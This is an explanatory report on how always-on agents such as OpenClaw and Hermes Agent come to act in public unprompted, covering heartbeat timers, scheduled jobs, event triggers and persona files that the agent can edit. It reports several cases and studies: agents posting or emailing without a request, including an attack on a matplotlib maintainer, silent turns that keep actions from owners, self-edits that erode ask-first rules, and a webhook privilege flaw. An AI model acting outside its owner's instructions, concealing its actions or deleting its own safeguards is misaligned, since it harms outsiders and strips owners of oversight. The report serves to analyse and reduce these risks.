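# How Always-On Personal AI Agents Come to Act in Public Without Being Asked

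## What always-on personal agents are and what counts as an unprompted public action

An always-on personal agent is a program that connects an AI language model to one person's computer, messages and online accounts, and keeps running while the person does something else. A chatbot produces text in response to its user, while an agent can also issue commands, or tool calls, that ordinary software carries out, such as sending an email, editing a file or publishing a web page. "Always-on" means that the agent can start work without a message from a user. Fortune (2026) made the same distinction by contrasting standard models, which wait for a prompt, with OpenClaw, the open-source program that made such agents popular in early 2026.

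The person who installs, configures and runs the agent is its owner (some sources say "operator"). Much of what these agents do concerns only the owner, such as sorting their inbox and keeping their calendar. But during 2026 some agents also published posts, wrote to strangers and started arguments without being asked. The design of the software largely explains how this happened. OpenClaw is a natural example to study because its code and documentation are public and several other products build on it or closely resemble it.

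### OpenClaw and its relatives

In November 2025 the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to O'Reilly, an owner could text the program on Telegram or WhatsApp to have it manage a calendar, triage email, run scripts or browse the web. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the project was called WhatsApp Relay before Clawdbot and was later renamed Moltbot, then OpenClaw. A post on the technology forum Hacker News drew wide attention to it in late January 2026. Within days the project had 2 million visitors and, by the same account, millions of installations, and Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought dedicated machines to run their agents around the clock. On GitHub, where developers publish code and star projects they like, OpenClaw gained 25,000 stars in a single day. Within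 two months it had passed the total that React, a web library, had taken more than a decade to reach.

The attention soon drew commercial interest. In mid-February, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the domain, was promoting itself as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison thought it looked like vaporware. Around the same time, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to a foundation. He next aimed to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would take a lot more thought about safety.

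The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit, has run the project since July 2026. At launch it named ten full-time staff and said that Steinberger would keep making the decisions, especially the technical ones. Steinberger also leads a team at OpenAI, which is a major donor to the Foundation and one of the labs whose models the project runs. The Foundation nonetheless describes the project as independent, and the licence lets anyone copy and change the code. The Foundation also reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but did not say what it was counting. These are presumably new installations, including some that their owners soon abandoned.

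OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 31 August 2026. *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (Dotson, 2026) describes a simpler installation with more default settings, sessions that several people can share, and tighter control over who can trigger an agent and where its credentials can go. Early versions had major security flaws. In September, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) confirmed the software firm's sponsorship. Releases continued into the autumn, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

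OpenClaw's main rival is Hermes Agent, which the New York lab Nous Research launched in February 2026. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Hermes had overtaken OpenClaw by about May in daily usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models. The two agents overlap in most of what they do. Hermes differs mainly in its memory and in writing new skills for itself after a long task. According to Nous Research's documentation, the Hermes setup program looks for an existing OpenClaw installation and offers to import its persona file, memories and skills. Microsoft's Scout and NVIDIA's NemoClaw build directly on OpenClaw.

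Much of what is true of OpenClaw's layout is also true of the other agents, though the defaults differ. In August 2026, OpenClaw compared its source code with that of its competitor Hermes and reported that Hermes by default refuses risky commands in scheduled jobs, while some other unattended runs can approve them automatically.

### Why people want one

Always-on agents are appealing because owners can delegate tasks without supervising them. *Agents Unleashed* reports that in the first weeks, owners had their agents organise schedules, watch over coding sessions and post to personal websites and newsletters. These posts reached the public, as the owners wanted. In industry, the Foundation says that engineering companies using NemoClaw have cut weeks of chip verification and simulation to hours, but this figure comes from a partnership announcement and has no published measurement behind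 it. Demand for these agents is clear, but evidence on the size of their benefits is generally thin.

Suppose an owner wants to negotiate with six car dealers by email. Replies arrive over several days, some late at night, and answering each one quickly may improve the price. A chatbot could draft every email, but the owner would still have to notice each reply, paste it in and send the answer. An always-on agent can handle the whole exchange, but only because it can write to outsiders while its owner is asleep. Making it wait for permission before each email would be safer, but would leave the owner with much of the work.

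Fortune reported enthusiasm for such agents, but also experts' warnings that they make too many errors, could go rogue and are vulnerable to malware. The people exposed to those risks are no longer mainly programmers. According to the Foundation, many OpenClaw users had never written code before.

### One ordinary turn

A turn is one run of the model from an incoming message or event to the final reply, including every tool call in between. For example, an owner might tell the agent on Telegram to ask the plumber whether Thursday still works. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a documentation page from before version 2.0, describes what happens next.

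The message goes first to the gateway, a long-running process on the owner's machine or on a server. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* says that most people install OpenClaw expecting a smarter chatbot but get this process instead. The gateway identifies the message's session (stored conversation) and queues the turn so that two turns in one session never run at the same time.

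OpenClaw then builds a system prompt, a long text that the model receives ahead of the conversation. It builds a new one for every turn because the model keeps no memory from one run to the next. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, this text includes guidance on tools, a list of available skills, a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight, and an instruction to act on actionable requests within the turn and continue until the work is done or blocked. The workspace files follow. These are plain text files such as AGENTS.md, which holds working instructions, and SOUL.md, the persona file, which describes the agent's character, tone and boundaries. By default, each file can contribute up to 20,000 characters, and all of them together up to 60,000. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the agent does not choose to read SOUL.md, because its text is already in the prompt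 when the model starts.

The gateway sends all this to the model, which may run on the owner's machine or on a provider's servers. The model returns a tool call to search the contacts for the plumber's address. OpenClaw runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then returns another tool call to send the email. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply for the owner instead of another tool call, and the gateway then delivers the reply to Telegram. The default time limit for a turn is 48 hours, so a turn can include a great many tool calls.

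The plumber got the email in the middle of the turn, before the owner saw anything. The owner's chat might even have stayed empty, because the model can return a reserved marker that means "no reply", which the gateway filters out.

The safety reminder in the system prompt would not have reliably stopped an ill-judged email either. OpenClaw's documentation describes such text as advisory. For enforcement, it refers owners to tool restrictions, approval gates (software checks that hold an action until a person allows it) and sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment. According to the OpenClaw project, sandboxing and the approval gate for shell commands were both off by default in late August 2026.

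### What lets an agent act without a message

The first event in this sequence does not have to be a text from the owner. According to theagentstack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, the agent appears to take initiative because the program accepts other kinds of input besides messages and processes them all in the same loop.

A timer starts a turn at fixed times or at intervals (about every half hour in Bau Lab's description), so the model runs even when nobody has written to it. The workspace files put the owner's general orders and the agent's persona in its instructions from the start, which gives that turn something to pursue. Skills, which are shareable packages of instructions often written by strangers, add tasks and methods the owner never spelled out. Standing credentials are logins and access tokens that the agent can use at any time without being granted access again. They let a tool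 call take effect in a real mailbox or GitHub account.

OpenClaw can also start a turn without a timer, for instance when an email arrives, so a stranger can set the agent to work by sending one. Credentials are harder to replace, because without a login most such turns could produce little more than a draft on the owner's disk.

### Public actions and the three grades of prompting

A public action is one that reaches anyone other than the owner, regardless of the size of the audience. A blog post counts, and so does an email to one plumber. A pull request, which is a proposed change to somebody else's code, counts because the people who maintain that code see it. Messages to the owner and edits to files that only the owner reads do not count. Sometimes only the destination matters. For example, the same command to push code is a public action if the repository is open to everyone but not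 if it is private.

An unprompted action is one that no specific user request triggered, though it may be covered by a standing instruction, which is a general order given once that applies to many later actions. There are therefore three grades of prompting, which differ in how much the owner decided in advance: the action was specifically requested, it was covered only by a standing instruction, or it was covered by neither.

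| Grade | Everyday example | What the owner settled in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific request | The owner asks the agent to email the plumber about Thursday | The recipient, the purpose and roughly the time |
| Standing instruction | The owner once said "answer my mail", and three weeks later the agent replies to a recruiter | The kind of action |
| Neither | An agent with the job of summarising the news emails the writer of an article to dispute a point | Nothing about writing to anyone |

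The reply to the recruiter and the email to the writer are both unprompted, but they need different explanations. For the reply, the question is how much a few general words can be taken to cover, while for the email it is where the aim came from.

The line between those cases is not sharp. As a workable rule, a standing instruction covers an act when it names that kind of act, such as "reply", "post" or "open pull requests". A description of character ("be bold") does not cover an email to a stranger, even if it made the email more likely. An order also counts as the owner's standing instruction only if the owner gave it. The agent can edit its own workspace files, as Bau Lab notes, and skills come from outside, so the model's instructions may contain orders that the owner never gave.

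Most disputed cases fall under standing instructions, and the agents' design makes this likely. When an owner makes a specific request, the chat history shows it, which leaves little to dispute except the quality of the work. Cases with no covering instruction are scarce because an owner who wants an agent to run unattended has to give it some general job, or it has nothing to do on its timed turns. Once the owner writes that job into the workspace files, the agent receives it on every later turn, so people can usually find wording that covers a given act.

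An owner's instructions also tend to be broad. "Answer my mail" covers a polite refusal to a recruiter and, on a literal reading, a furious reply to a journalist. The owner can truthfully say that nobody asked for the furious reply, but the journalist can point out that the owner set up a machine to answer letters. The best-known dispute of 2026, over an agent that published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, raises the same question about what the owner's general instructions covered.

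Outsiders can seldom tell whether an agent's public action was unprompted, because the owner holds the workspace files and the transcript. OpenClaw's audit log would be little help even if the owner published it, because it records that a tool ran and how the run ended but omits the messages and the content of the tool calls.

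## Scheduled wake-ups: how a timer starts a turn without a user message

The gateway that receives the owner's messages also runs a timer. Each time the timer fires, the gateway can send the model a fixed piece of text in place of a user's message, and the model then runs a complete turn. OpenClaw calls this a heartbeat. According to its documentation page *Heartbeat*, as of July 2026, the purpose is to let the model "surface anything that needs attention without spamming you". The intended result is a private message to the owner, for instance about an urgent email. But the turn uses the same loop of tool calls as any other, so the model may also be able to answer the email.

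### One heartbeat, step by step

Heartbeats run every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the owner connects to Anthropic's models with an account login or token. The owner can turn them off by setting the interval to zero.

Suppose the timer fires at 14:00. The gateway first checks whether to start a turn. If the owner has set active hours and 14:00 falls outside them, the gateway skips the heartbeat. If another turn or a scheduled job is already running, it tries again later.

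Next, OpenClaw assembles the model's input. By default a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the model gets the stored conversation as well as the workspace files. According to estimates in OpenClaw's documentation, this history can come to about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a fresh session would cut a run to between 2,000 and 5,000. The documentation presents the fresh session as a way to save money, but using one probably affects the agent's behaviour too. With the full history, an argument the agent was following at noon is still in its context at 14:00.

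The user message comes last. In July the default text was four short sentences instructing the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md if it existed, to follow it strictly, not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw sends this text verbatim in the user's role. It also flags the run internally and adds a section about heartbeats to the system prompt, so the model has some indication that a timer is involved. Still, the text appears where an order from the owner would, though the owner may never have read it.

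HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist file in the workspace. OpenClaw's example has three items: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the owner during the day if nothing else is pending, and note what is missing when a task is blocked. The file can also list tasks with separate intervals, such as checking the mail every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. Each run then includes only the tasks that are due. If none are due, OpenClaw skips the run without calling the model.

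The model then starts making tool calls. To scan an inbox, it lists the new messages and perhaps opens one. The heartbeat cycle itself does not distinguish between a call that reads mail and one that sends it. Unless the owner has set a general time limit, a heartbeat at the default interval can last up to ten minutes. This is far less than the 48 hours allowed for an ordinary turn, but long enough to write and publish a blog post.

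Finally, the model replies. If the reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK, OpenClaw removes the marker and drops the remaining text if it is no longer than 300 characters. The allowance is presumably there because models tend to add a polite sentence, but it could also hide something important. If the model replied "HEARTBEAT_OK. I answered two comments on the blog and opened a pull request", the owner would never receive this notice of three public actions. OpenClaw instructs the model to leave the marker out of any alert, so this would happen only if the model misused it. The owner might not notice the omission later either, because the chat history in OpenClaw's control panel hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgments, though the underlying transcript can still contain them.

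### An empty checklist and a missing one

If HEARTBEAT.md exists but contains only blank lines, headings, comments or unfilled checklist items, OpenClaw skips the heartbeat to save a model call. If the file is missing, the heartbeat still runs and, in the documentation's words, "the model decides what to do", so an owner can't stop the heartbeats by deleting the file.

When there is no checklist, HEARTBEAT_OK is the obvious reply to the default prompt, and a well-behaved model will usually give it. But the model still has the main conversation and the other workspace files in its context, and either may contain something that looks unfinished. The prompt's sentence about old tasks covers only the conversation, not an ambition in the persona file or a general order in AGENTS.md. Like the rest of the prompt, that sentence is only advisory.

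### Where the reply goes and what the tools can do

The `target` setting determines where OpenClaw sends the model's final reply. The owner can choose a particular channel, the last conversation used ("last"), or no delivery ("none"). In July the default was "none", and the documentation recommended it to owners who "only want internal state updates". A reader could easily take this to mean that the agent will observe without changing anything.

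According to OpenClaw, a heartbeat with its target set to "none" still runs, but the reply isn't delivered externally, and heartbeats in general are full agent turns. The code change that made "none" the default, *fix(heartbeat): default target none and internalize relay prompts*, included a test of this behaviour. The test queued a reminder about rotating log files, set the target to "none" and started a heartbeat. It confirmed that the heartbeat ran and that OpenClaw sent no WhatsApp message. The test used a canned reply instead of a real model, so it involved no tool calls.

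According to the October 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, tool policy and sandboxing control whether a turn may execute commands, and these settings are separate from `target`. The page also explains how OpenClaw's status command reports a message that the agent sent with its message tool during a heartbeat, so that tool evidently works in these turns. An agent with a GitHub login can therefore post a comment at 03:00 and end the turn with HEARTBEAT_OK, so that no message appears in its owner's chat.

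The February change also altered the prompt for some heartbeats. A heartbeat can carry a due reminder or the result of a background command, and OpenClaw used to add a request to relay this to the user. When there is nowhere to send the reply, the prompt now says "Handle this reminder internally" and includes an instruction not to relay it unless explicitly requested. The developers wanted to stop background checks from producing unwanted messages, and there is little sense in requesting a report that nobody will receive. But "handle" is still an instruction to act. If the reminder is "answer the reviewer's comments", the prompt instructs the model to deal with the reviewer without telling the user.

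By October, owners could learn about some results that had not triggered a notification. When the model reports a meaningful result but marks it as not worth a notification, OpenClaw keeps it as background for the next turn the owner starts in that session, so the model can mention it then. However, OpenClaw keeps only the latest such result, so if an agent acts several times overnight, its owner could hear about only the last action.

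### How small chances add up

A timer that fires every 30 minutes wakes the agent 48 times a day, or 26 times if it runs only during active hours from 09:00 to 22:00. Suppose, for illustration, that each wake-up has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to an unrequested public act. The chance of no such act in n wake-ups is then 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Setting | Wake-ups per day | Wake-ups in 30 days | Chance of at least one act | Expected number of acts |
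| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 30 minutes, all day | 48 | 1,440 | 76% | 1.4 |
| Every 30 minutes, 09:00 to 22:00 | 26 | 780 | 54% | 0.8 |
| Every hour, all day | 24 | 720 | 51% | 0.7 |

The 0.1% is an invented figure, and the wake-up counts are upper limits because OpenClaw skips some heartbeats when the agent is busy or the checklist is empty. At this assumed rate, about 95% of days would pass without incident, so an owner who watches an agent behave well for a whole day learns very little about how it will behave over a month.

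The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. One agent's heartbeats share the same workspace files, the same logins and much of the same history, so the risk probably differs a great deal between agents. Suppose nine agents in ten never act publicly without a request, while the tenth has a 1% chance of doing so at each wake-up. The average chance is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of agents would do so during the month, each about 14 times. Limiting wake-ups to active hours would hardly help their owners, because 780 wake-ups at 1% still make at least one such act almost certain.

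The second explanation is probably closer to the truth, since an agent with no general instructions and no public accounts has little reason or means to post. If so, an owner gains more from checking the agent's access and standing instructions than from waking it less often.

### Scheduled jobs

A heartbeat repeats one general instruction, while each scheduled job has its own instruction and timetable, such as "send the daily report at nine". Early versions of OpenClaw called these cron jobs, after the Unix scheduler, and the project has called them automations since August 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, a job can run once, at regular intervals or on a calendar pattern, and its output can go to a chat, to another web service or nowhere.

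Jobs often run in a fresh session without the main conversation, so the job's text has to contain whatever the model needs to know. This makes it easier to find out later why an agent acted. If the text includes "post a summary to the blog", that is a standing instruction to publish the post. When a heartbeat leads to the same post, the only record of the reason may be a general prompt and a long conversation.

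Scheduled jobs typically go wrong by continuing to run after they are no longer needed. An owner might set up a daily public progress report for a project and then forget to cancel it when the project ends. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the notes for the August release, describes a safeguard that switches off a recurring job after ten consecutive failures. That safeguard would not stop the unwanted report as long as it keeps posting successfully.

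OpenClaw has increasingly moved work from heartbeats to jobs. An earlier guide, *Cron vs Heartbeat*, recommended heartbeats for checking an inbox every half hour and for watching a calendar, because the agent could combine several checks and use the context of the conversation. The October documentation recommends a separate automation for each task. This gives an inbox check its own written instruction and run history, but requires some extra model calls.

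In a February post about coding agents that lacked scheduling, Willison (2026) called it the other "killer feature" of this kind of software. The same day, Anthropic announced scheduled tasks for its general agent, Cowork. These tasks ran only while the owner's computer was awake and the application was open, and Cowork ran any missed ones later. An agent on a dedicated machine that never sleeps avoids these interruptions, which helps explain why OpenClaw's early users bought such machines.

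### New mail and other events

Events can also start a turn. OpenClaw can watch a Gmail account and begin a run when mail arrives. An automation can check a condition as often as every 30 seconds, or follow a stream of events, and run when something changes. A trigger could start the agent within a minute of a comment posted at 02:10, while a heartbeat might not come until 02:30, a delay that is sometimes useful in an argument.

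The August release enabled these condition and stream triggers by default, but they have no effect until either a person or the agent itself creates an automation that uses them.

Events give people other than the owner some control over when the agent runs. OpenClaw's newer watcher for ordinary IMAP mailboxes limits that control. It is off by default, accepts mail only from authenticated senders on a list, and passes each message to a restricted agent that cannot send or modify mail. *CVE-2026-43566* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in another OpenClaw safeguard, which was supposed to reduce a heartbeat's privileges when the event behind it contained untrusted content. In versions from 2026.4.7 until the fix in 2026.4.14, the check skipped events that arrived through webhooks, which are web addresses where other services can send notifications.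 An attacker could use such an event to start a turn that kept privileges similar to the owner's. The entry lists the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

According to the October documentation, setting the heartbeat interval to zero removes only the regular timer. Events can still start a turn, such as when a background command finishes. That turn gets the ordinary 48-hour limit, even if a ten-minute heartbeat launched the command. To stop these turns, an owner has to change a different setting.

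### Jobs that the agent sets for itself

The model can create and change automations with a tool call. Often the owner has asked for this, for example by requesting a reminder in 20 minutes. But the tool does not require a request, and the default heartbeat prompt in October included an instruction to use it for recurring work. Some jobs can also set their own next run time, within bounds that the owner sets. OpenClaw limits the tools that such jobs may use, but an agent can still arrange turns that its owner never scheduled.

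The agent can also shape its later turns by rewriting the checklist. Since August, OpenClaw has kept the checklist in a database, under the name "monitor scratch", and added it to the end of the heartbeat prompt. When the model reports the result of a heartbeat, it can include a full replacement for the checklist. In July the agent could already edit HEARTBEAT.md like any other file, although OpenClaw described this as something the owner would ask for.

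Suppose an agent finds a harsh review of its owner's software at 14:00 and writes "follow up on the review" into the checklist. At 14:30 the model receives those words as part of a user message and posts a reply. The log of the second turn contains an instruction that seems to cover the post, but the model wrote it during the earlier turn, and it was never a standing instruction from the owner. An investigator would also need the transcript of the earlier turn to establish this.

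For a few months OpenClaw also experimented with creating such tasks automatically. A changelog at changelogs-info (2026) lists "follow-up commitments" as an opt-in feature of the 29 April release. The software extracted possible follow-ups from conversations and delivered them in later heartbeats, so a passing remark could become a task that nobody had set. OpenClaw removed the feature in August, deleted the stored commitments and advised owners to create explicit automations instead.

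| What starts the turn | Who decides when it runs | Where its instruction comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heartbeat | The timer, every 30 minutes by default | The default prompt and a checklist |
| Scheduled job | The owner, when creating the job | The text of the job |
| Event trigger | Often an outsider, by sending mail or changing something | The text of the job, plus the content of the event |
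| Job set by the agent | The model, within the owner's bounds | Text written by the model |

### The heartbeat in Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent uses the same word for a narrower feature. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a Hermes heartbeat exists only if the user creates one by typing an interval and an instruction into a conversation. The documentation's example checks every 15 minutes whether the automated tests for a pull request have finished. Each conversation can have one heartbeat, and the shortest interval is 60 seconds.

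The timer never interrupts a turn, and user messages go first. If the agent is busy or offline for several intervals, it runs one heartbeat afterwards instead of one for each missed interval. In messaging apps, resetting or leaving the conversation permanently clears the heartbeat. OpenClaw's heartbeat, by comparison, belongs to the agent and continues across conversations until the owner disables it.

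Hermes also adds text to each heartbeat telling the model to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The documentation calls this a "don't-invent-work guard". Like OpenClaw's advice about old tasks, it works only if the model complies. As in OpenClaw, a heartbeat can also be silent. If the model ends with a silence marker, the user receives no message but can still see approval requests and failures. The model has the same tools as in any other turn.

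The important difference is therefore who writes the instruction. A fresh OpenClaw installation can run heartbeats on the developers' wording, leaving the model to decide whether anything needs doing. In Hermes, every heartbeat starts from an instruction that a user wrote for that purpose. That instruction can still be too broad ("keep an eye on the project and deal with any problems"), but at least someone can examine it. Hermes also has scheduled jobs that survive a reset, and an owner can forget those as easily as OpenClaw's.

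### How OpenClaw's defaults changed during 2026

The default heartbeat prompt was considerably more open-ended in early January. A copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) dated 7 January gives a prompt in which the mention of HEARTBEAT.md is followed by "Consider outstanding tasks" and a suggestion to check up sometimes "on your human" during the day. By late February the developers had replaced this with the stricter wording still in use in July. The July documentation still described the default prompt as "intentionally broad" and explained the two January phrases, although neither was in the prompt any more.

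The destination of the reply changed more often. A copy of the same page from 13 January, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), gives "last" as the default, so the reply went to whichever outside conversation the agent had used most recently, which could be a group chat. Even a heartbeat that made no tool calls could therefore act in public by posting a summary of the owner's inbox where friends or colleagues would see it. OpenClaw's edit history shows that the default changed to "none" on 25 February. Around the same time, the developers blocked heartbeats from sending direct messages at all, then allowed them again in the next release, according to OpenClaw's (2026) notes for version 2026.2.25.

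Setting the target to "none" kept stray reports from reaching bystanders, but by default it also left owners without any word from a heartbeat unless the model used a tool to send a message. In August the developers tried to solve both problems. The messaging notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) list one change that sent alerts to the last conversation by default and another that restricted them to the configured owner. The second is the default in the October documentation, so alerts go to the owner's direct messages and never to a group.

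| | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default prompt | Read the checklist, consider outstanding tasks, sometimes check up on the owner | Follow the checklist strictly, do not infer old tasks, otherwise reply HEARTBEAT_OK | Follow the checklist, use automations for recurring work, do not infer old tasks, otherwise reply NO_REPLY |
| Checklist | HEARTBEAT.md | HEARTBEAT.md | Text in a database |
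| Default destination of the reply | Last conversation used | None | The owner's direct messages |

A smaller change may matter more for unprompted actions. In July, OpenClaw would run the regular heartbeat even if it could not work out how to reach the owner directly, so nobody would get a report. In October, it skipped the heartbeat in that case, before calling the model. Owners can still choose "none" to get silent turns with working tools, but these are no longer the default. The first alert also explains the periodic checks and how to keep them internal, which helps owners who did not know their agent had a timer.

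The August release turned the heartbeat into an automation that OpenClaw manages, so it now appears in the same list as the owner's own jobs. OpenClaw also stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md while running, and owners who upgraded had to use a repair command to move the file's contents into the new system. Some owners may have kept restrictions in that file, such as "never post anything without asking me". Until they ran the command, the heartbeat prompt would no longer have included those restrictions.

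In the October version, OpenClaw wakes an agent even if it has no checklist, provided that OpenClaw can reach the agent's owner. It also loads the workspace files at every heartbeat unless the owner chooses a lighter setting. The model therefore receives the general orders in AGENTS.md and the character description in SOUL.md up to 48 times a day, even when the timer adds no task.

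## Persona and instruction files that the owner and the agent can both edit

At each heartbeat, the model receives its general orders and character description from ordinary text files in a folder called the workspace. The owner can change these files in any editor, and the agent can change them with the tools it uses for other files. The files also contain OpenClaw's default rules on when to ask before acting in public. The developers reworded those rules during 2026.

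### What the files hold and when the model receives them

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes AGENTS.md as the main file governing how an agent behaves. The workspace also contains the persona file, SOUL.md. It can hold USER.md, which covers the owner's preferences, relationships and current projects, and MEMORY.md, which stores facts and decisions the agent may need much later. The agent also keeps daily notes, which the model normally sees only if it opens or searches them. The loading rules below come mostly from OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*.

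| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTS.md | Working rules, priorities, periodic checks | Every session, including sub-agents |
| SOUL.md | Character, tone, boundaries | Every session, but not sub-agents (as of May 2026) |
| USER.md | Facts about the owner and the owner's preferences | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and lessons | The owner's private main session only |

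Sub-agents are helper runs that the main agent starts for larger tasks. In May, OpenClaw gave them only AGENTS.md and a file of notes about tools. If an owner had written "never publish without asking" only in SOUL.md, a sub-agent drafting a blog post would not have received the rule. Rules can also be lost from long files, because OpenClaw shortens these before adding them to the prompt. A rule in the part that was cut has no effect unless the model opens the full file.

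USER.md has become more like a list of orders. In February it held the owner's name, preferred form of address, time zone and personal notes, according to *Agents of Chaos*. By October, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* instructed the agent to record stable preferences in USER.md as directives beginning with words like "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". Suppose an owner remarks that it was good that a reviewer got such a quick answer, and the agent writes "Always answer reviewers quickly". The model will receive a general order on every turn, though the owner only made a passing comment.

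The name SOUL.md alludes to researchers' discovery in December 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude could partly reconstruct a document used in training to shape its values. SOUL.md's essay *What Makes an AI, Itself?*, credited to an agent named Clawd, recounts this and links to OpenClaw's template. Training built the Claude document's influence into the model, where an owner can't edit it. SOUL.md, however, is only text in the prompt, so if someone deletes a sentence, the model no longer receives it.

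### Who can change the files

OpenClaw's control panel has an editor for these files, so an owner can change them without programming knowledge. The agent is at least as free to edit them. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with a note to the agent that the file is "yours to evolve". AGENTS.md includes an instruction to update AGENTS.md itself after learning a lesson, so the agent may rewrite the rules about when it should ask.

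The SOUL.md template also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change to that file. In July, OpenClaw did not deliver the final reply from a heartbeat by default, so an agent that edited its persona during a heartbeat and reported the change in that reply would have followed the instruction without the owner hearing about it. The default AGENTS.md has no similar instruction for changes to itself, USER.md or MEMORY.md.

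Owners may also remove safeguards without meaning to. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that owners can paste into a chat to have the agent rewrite its persona. One step is to delete every rule that sounds corporate, meaning anything that might appear in an employee handbook. The July persona file's line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" would fit that description, so an owner who only wanted a funnier assistant could lose it. The guide does recommend keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md, where a similar rule would survive the rewrite.

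*Is this machine playing?* (2026) used a persona file modelled on OpenClaw's that ends "Don't modify this file. Read only." Just above that line is an instruction for the agent to read and update its files. The model has to decide which instruction applies, and nothing in the text prevents an edit. OpenClaw's configuration tool, by contrast, enforced a restriction in May by rejecting changes to the settings that control approval of shell commands. An owner can also restrict write access to the workspace, but the default files are written for an agent that can edit them.

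Outsiders may also be able to influence the files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) classifies SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md as the agent's identity, and warns that attackers have several ways to inject text into these files.

### How repeated self-editing could change behaviour

Suppose an owner complains that the agent took too long to answer a customer. The agent adds "reply to customers promptly" to AGENTS.md. A week later, the owner misses a sale because a draft was waiting for approval, and the agent adds "do not wait for approval on routine replies". Each edit addresses a real problem, but both now apply on every turn. The model might treat answering an angry public complaint as a routine reply, and the agent could then argue with a customer in public even though the owner never decided that it should.

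*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this process. The researchers built a simulated personal assistant with a fictional user's email, calendar and other records, and files organised much like OpenClaw's. The agent first completed ordinary tasks, received feedback and updated its instructions, its memory procedures or its skills. The researchers then turned off updates and gave it tasks in which its new habits might be unsafe. They gave the same tasks to an agent that had never updated itself.

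Agents that had changed their instruction files had safety failures in 93 of 240 later tests (39%), which the researchers attributed to the updates. Agents without updates had no failures on these tests. This comparison greatly exaggerates the ordinary risk because the researchers had searched for tasks that only the updated agent failed. Across all the candidate tasks they tried and all three kinds of update, the failure rate was 32% with updates and 24% without. That gap is more informative, though the search for failures also shaped those tasks.

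In the instruction-file failures, a rule with a word such as "always" often overrode an earlier safety notice. The directives that OpenClaw now recommends for USER.md are worryingly similar. Other updates turned urgency or completeness into permission to skip confirmation. But updating also raised the agents' completion rate on later tasks from 36% to 47%, so forbidding all self-editing may make an agent less useful.

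A rule about asking first is especially easy to lose because asking takes time. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied automated loops that edit an agent's instructions and keep an edit if the agent then completes more tasks. In one simulation, the agent had to clear old entries from a computer system under four written safeguards, including one to ask the owner first. When the agent had only three steps per task, following the safeguards left too few steps to finish many of the tasks. Even a loop that required statistically significant improvement accepted deletion of the asking rule in 15 of 20 attempts that began with all four safeguards. Liu and Long deliberately proposed most of the deletions, and OpenClaw has no equivalent system for scoring edits to its workspace files. But an owner who praises speed and complains about questions creates similar pressure to drop the rule.

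Without such pressure, rewriting seems less harmful. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, starting from nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in all nine runs, usually after one to three versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. In an extended run, it produced 101 versions, mostly swapping one set of impressive adjectives for another. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the values in the prompts throughout. These results are evidence about the text of the prompts, not about what an agent with a mailbox would do.

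*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) likewise measured self-descriptions. Each of its 25 simulated agents had a fixed "soul file" and a second identity that it could revise. Few agents revised theirs (five, two and one in three 40-step runs). In a longer pilot, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, about a quarter of them against deceiving themselves. So self-editing can add restrictions as well as remove them, although the researchers caution that a new boundary does not prove a change in conduct.

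Persona text can change an agent's conduct when someone other than the agent edits it. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. When only SOUL.md was changed, the average length of posts and comments ranged from 9 words for a reserved persona to 261 for an explanatory one. A combative persona used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. Changes to AGENTS.md had smaller effects. Each version was tested with only one agent, and the scheduled prompt named the file under test, which probably increased that file's effect.

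Wilson and colleagues prevented the agents from editing SOUL.md, citing the case of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. They left self-editing to future work, so their study can't show how quickly a persona drifts in normal use.

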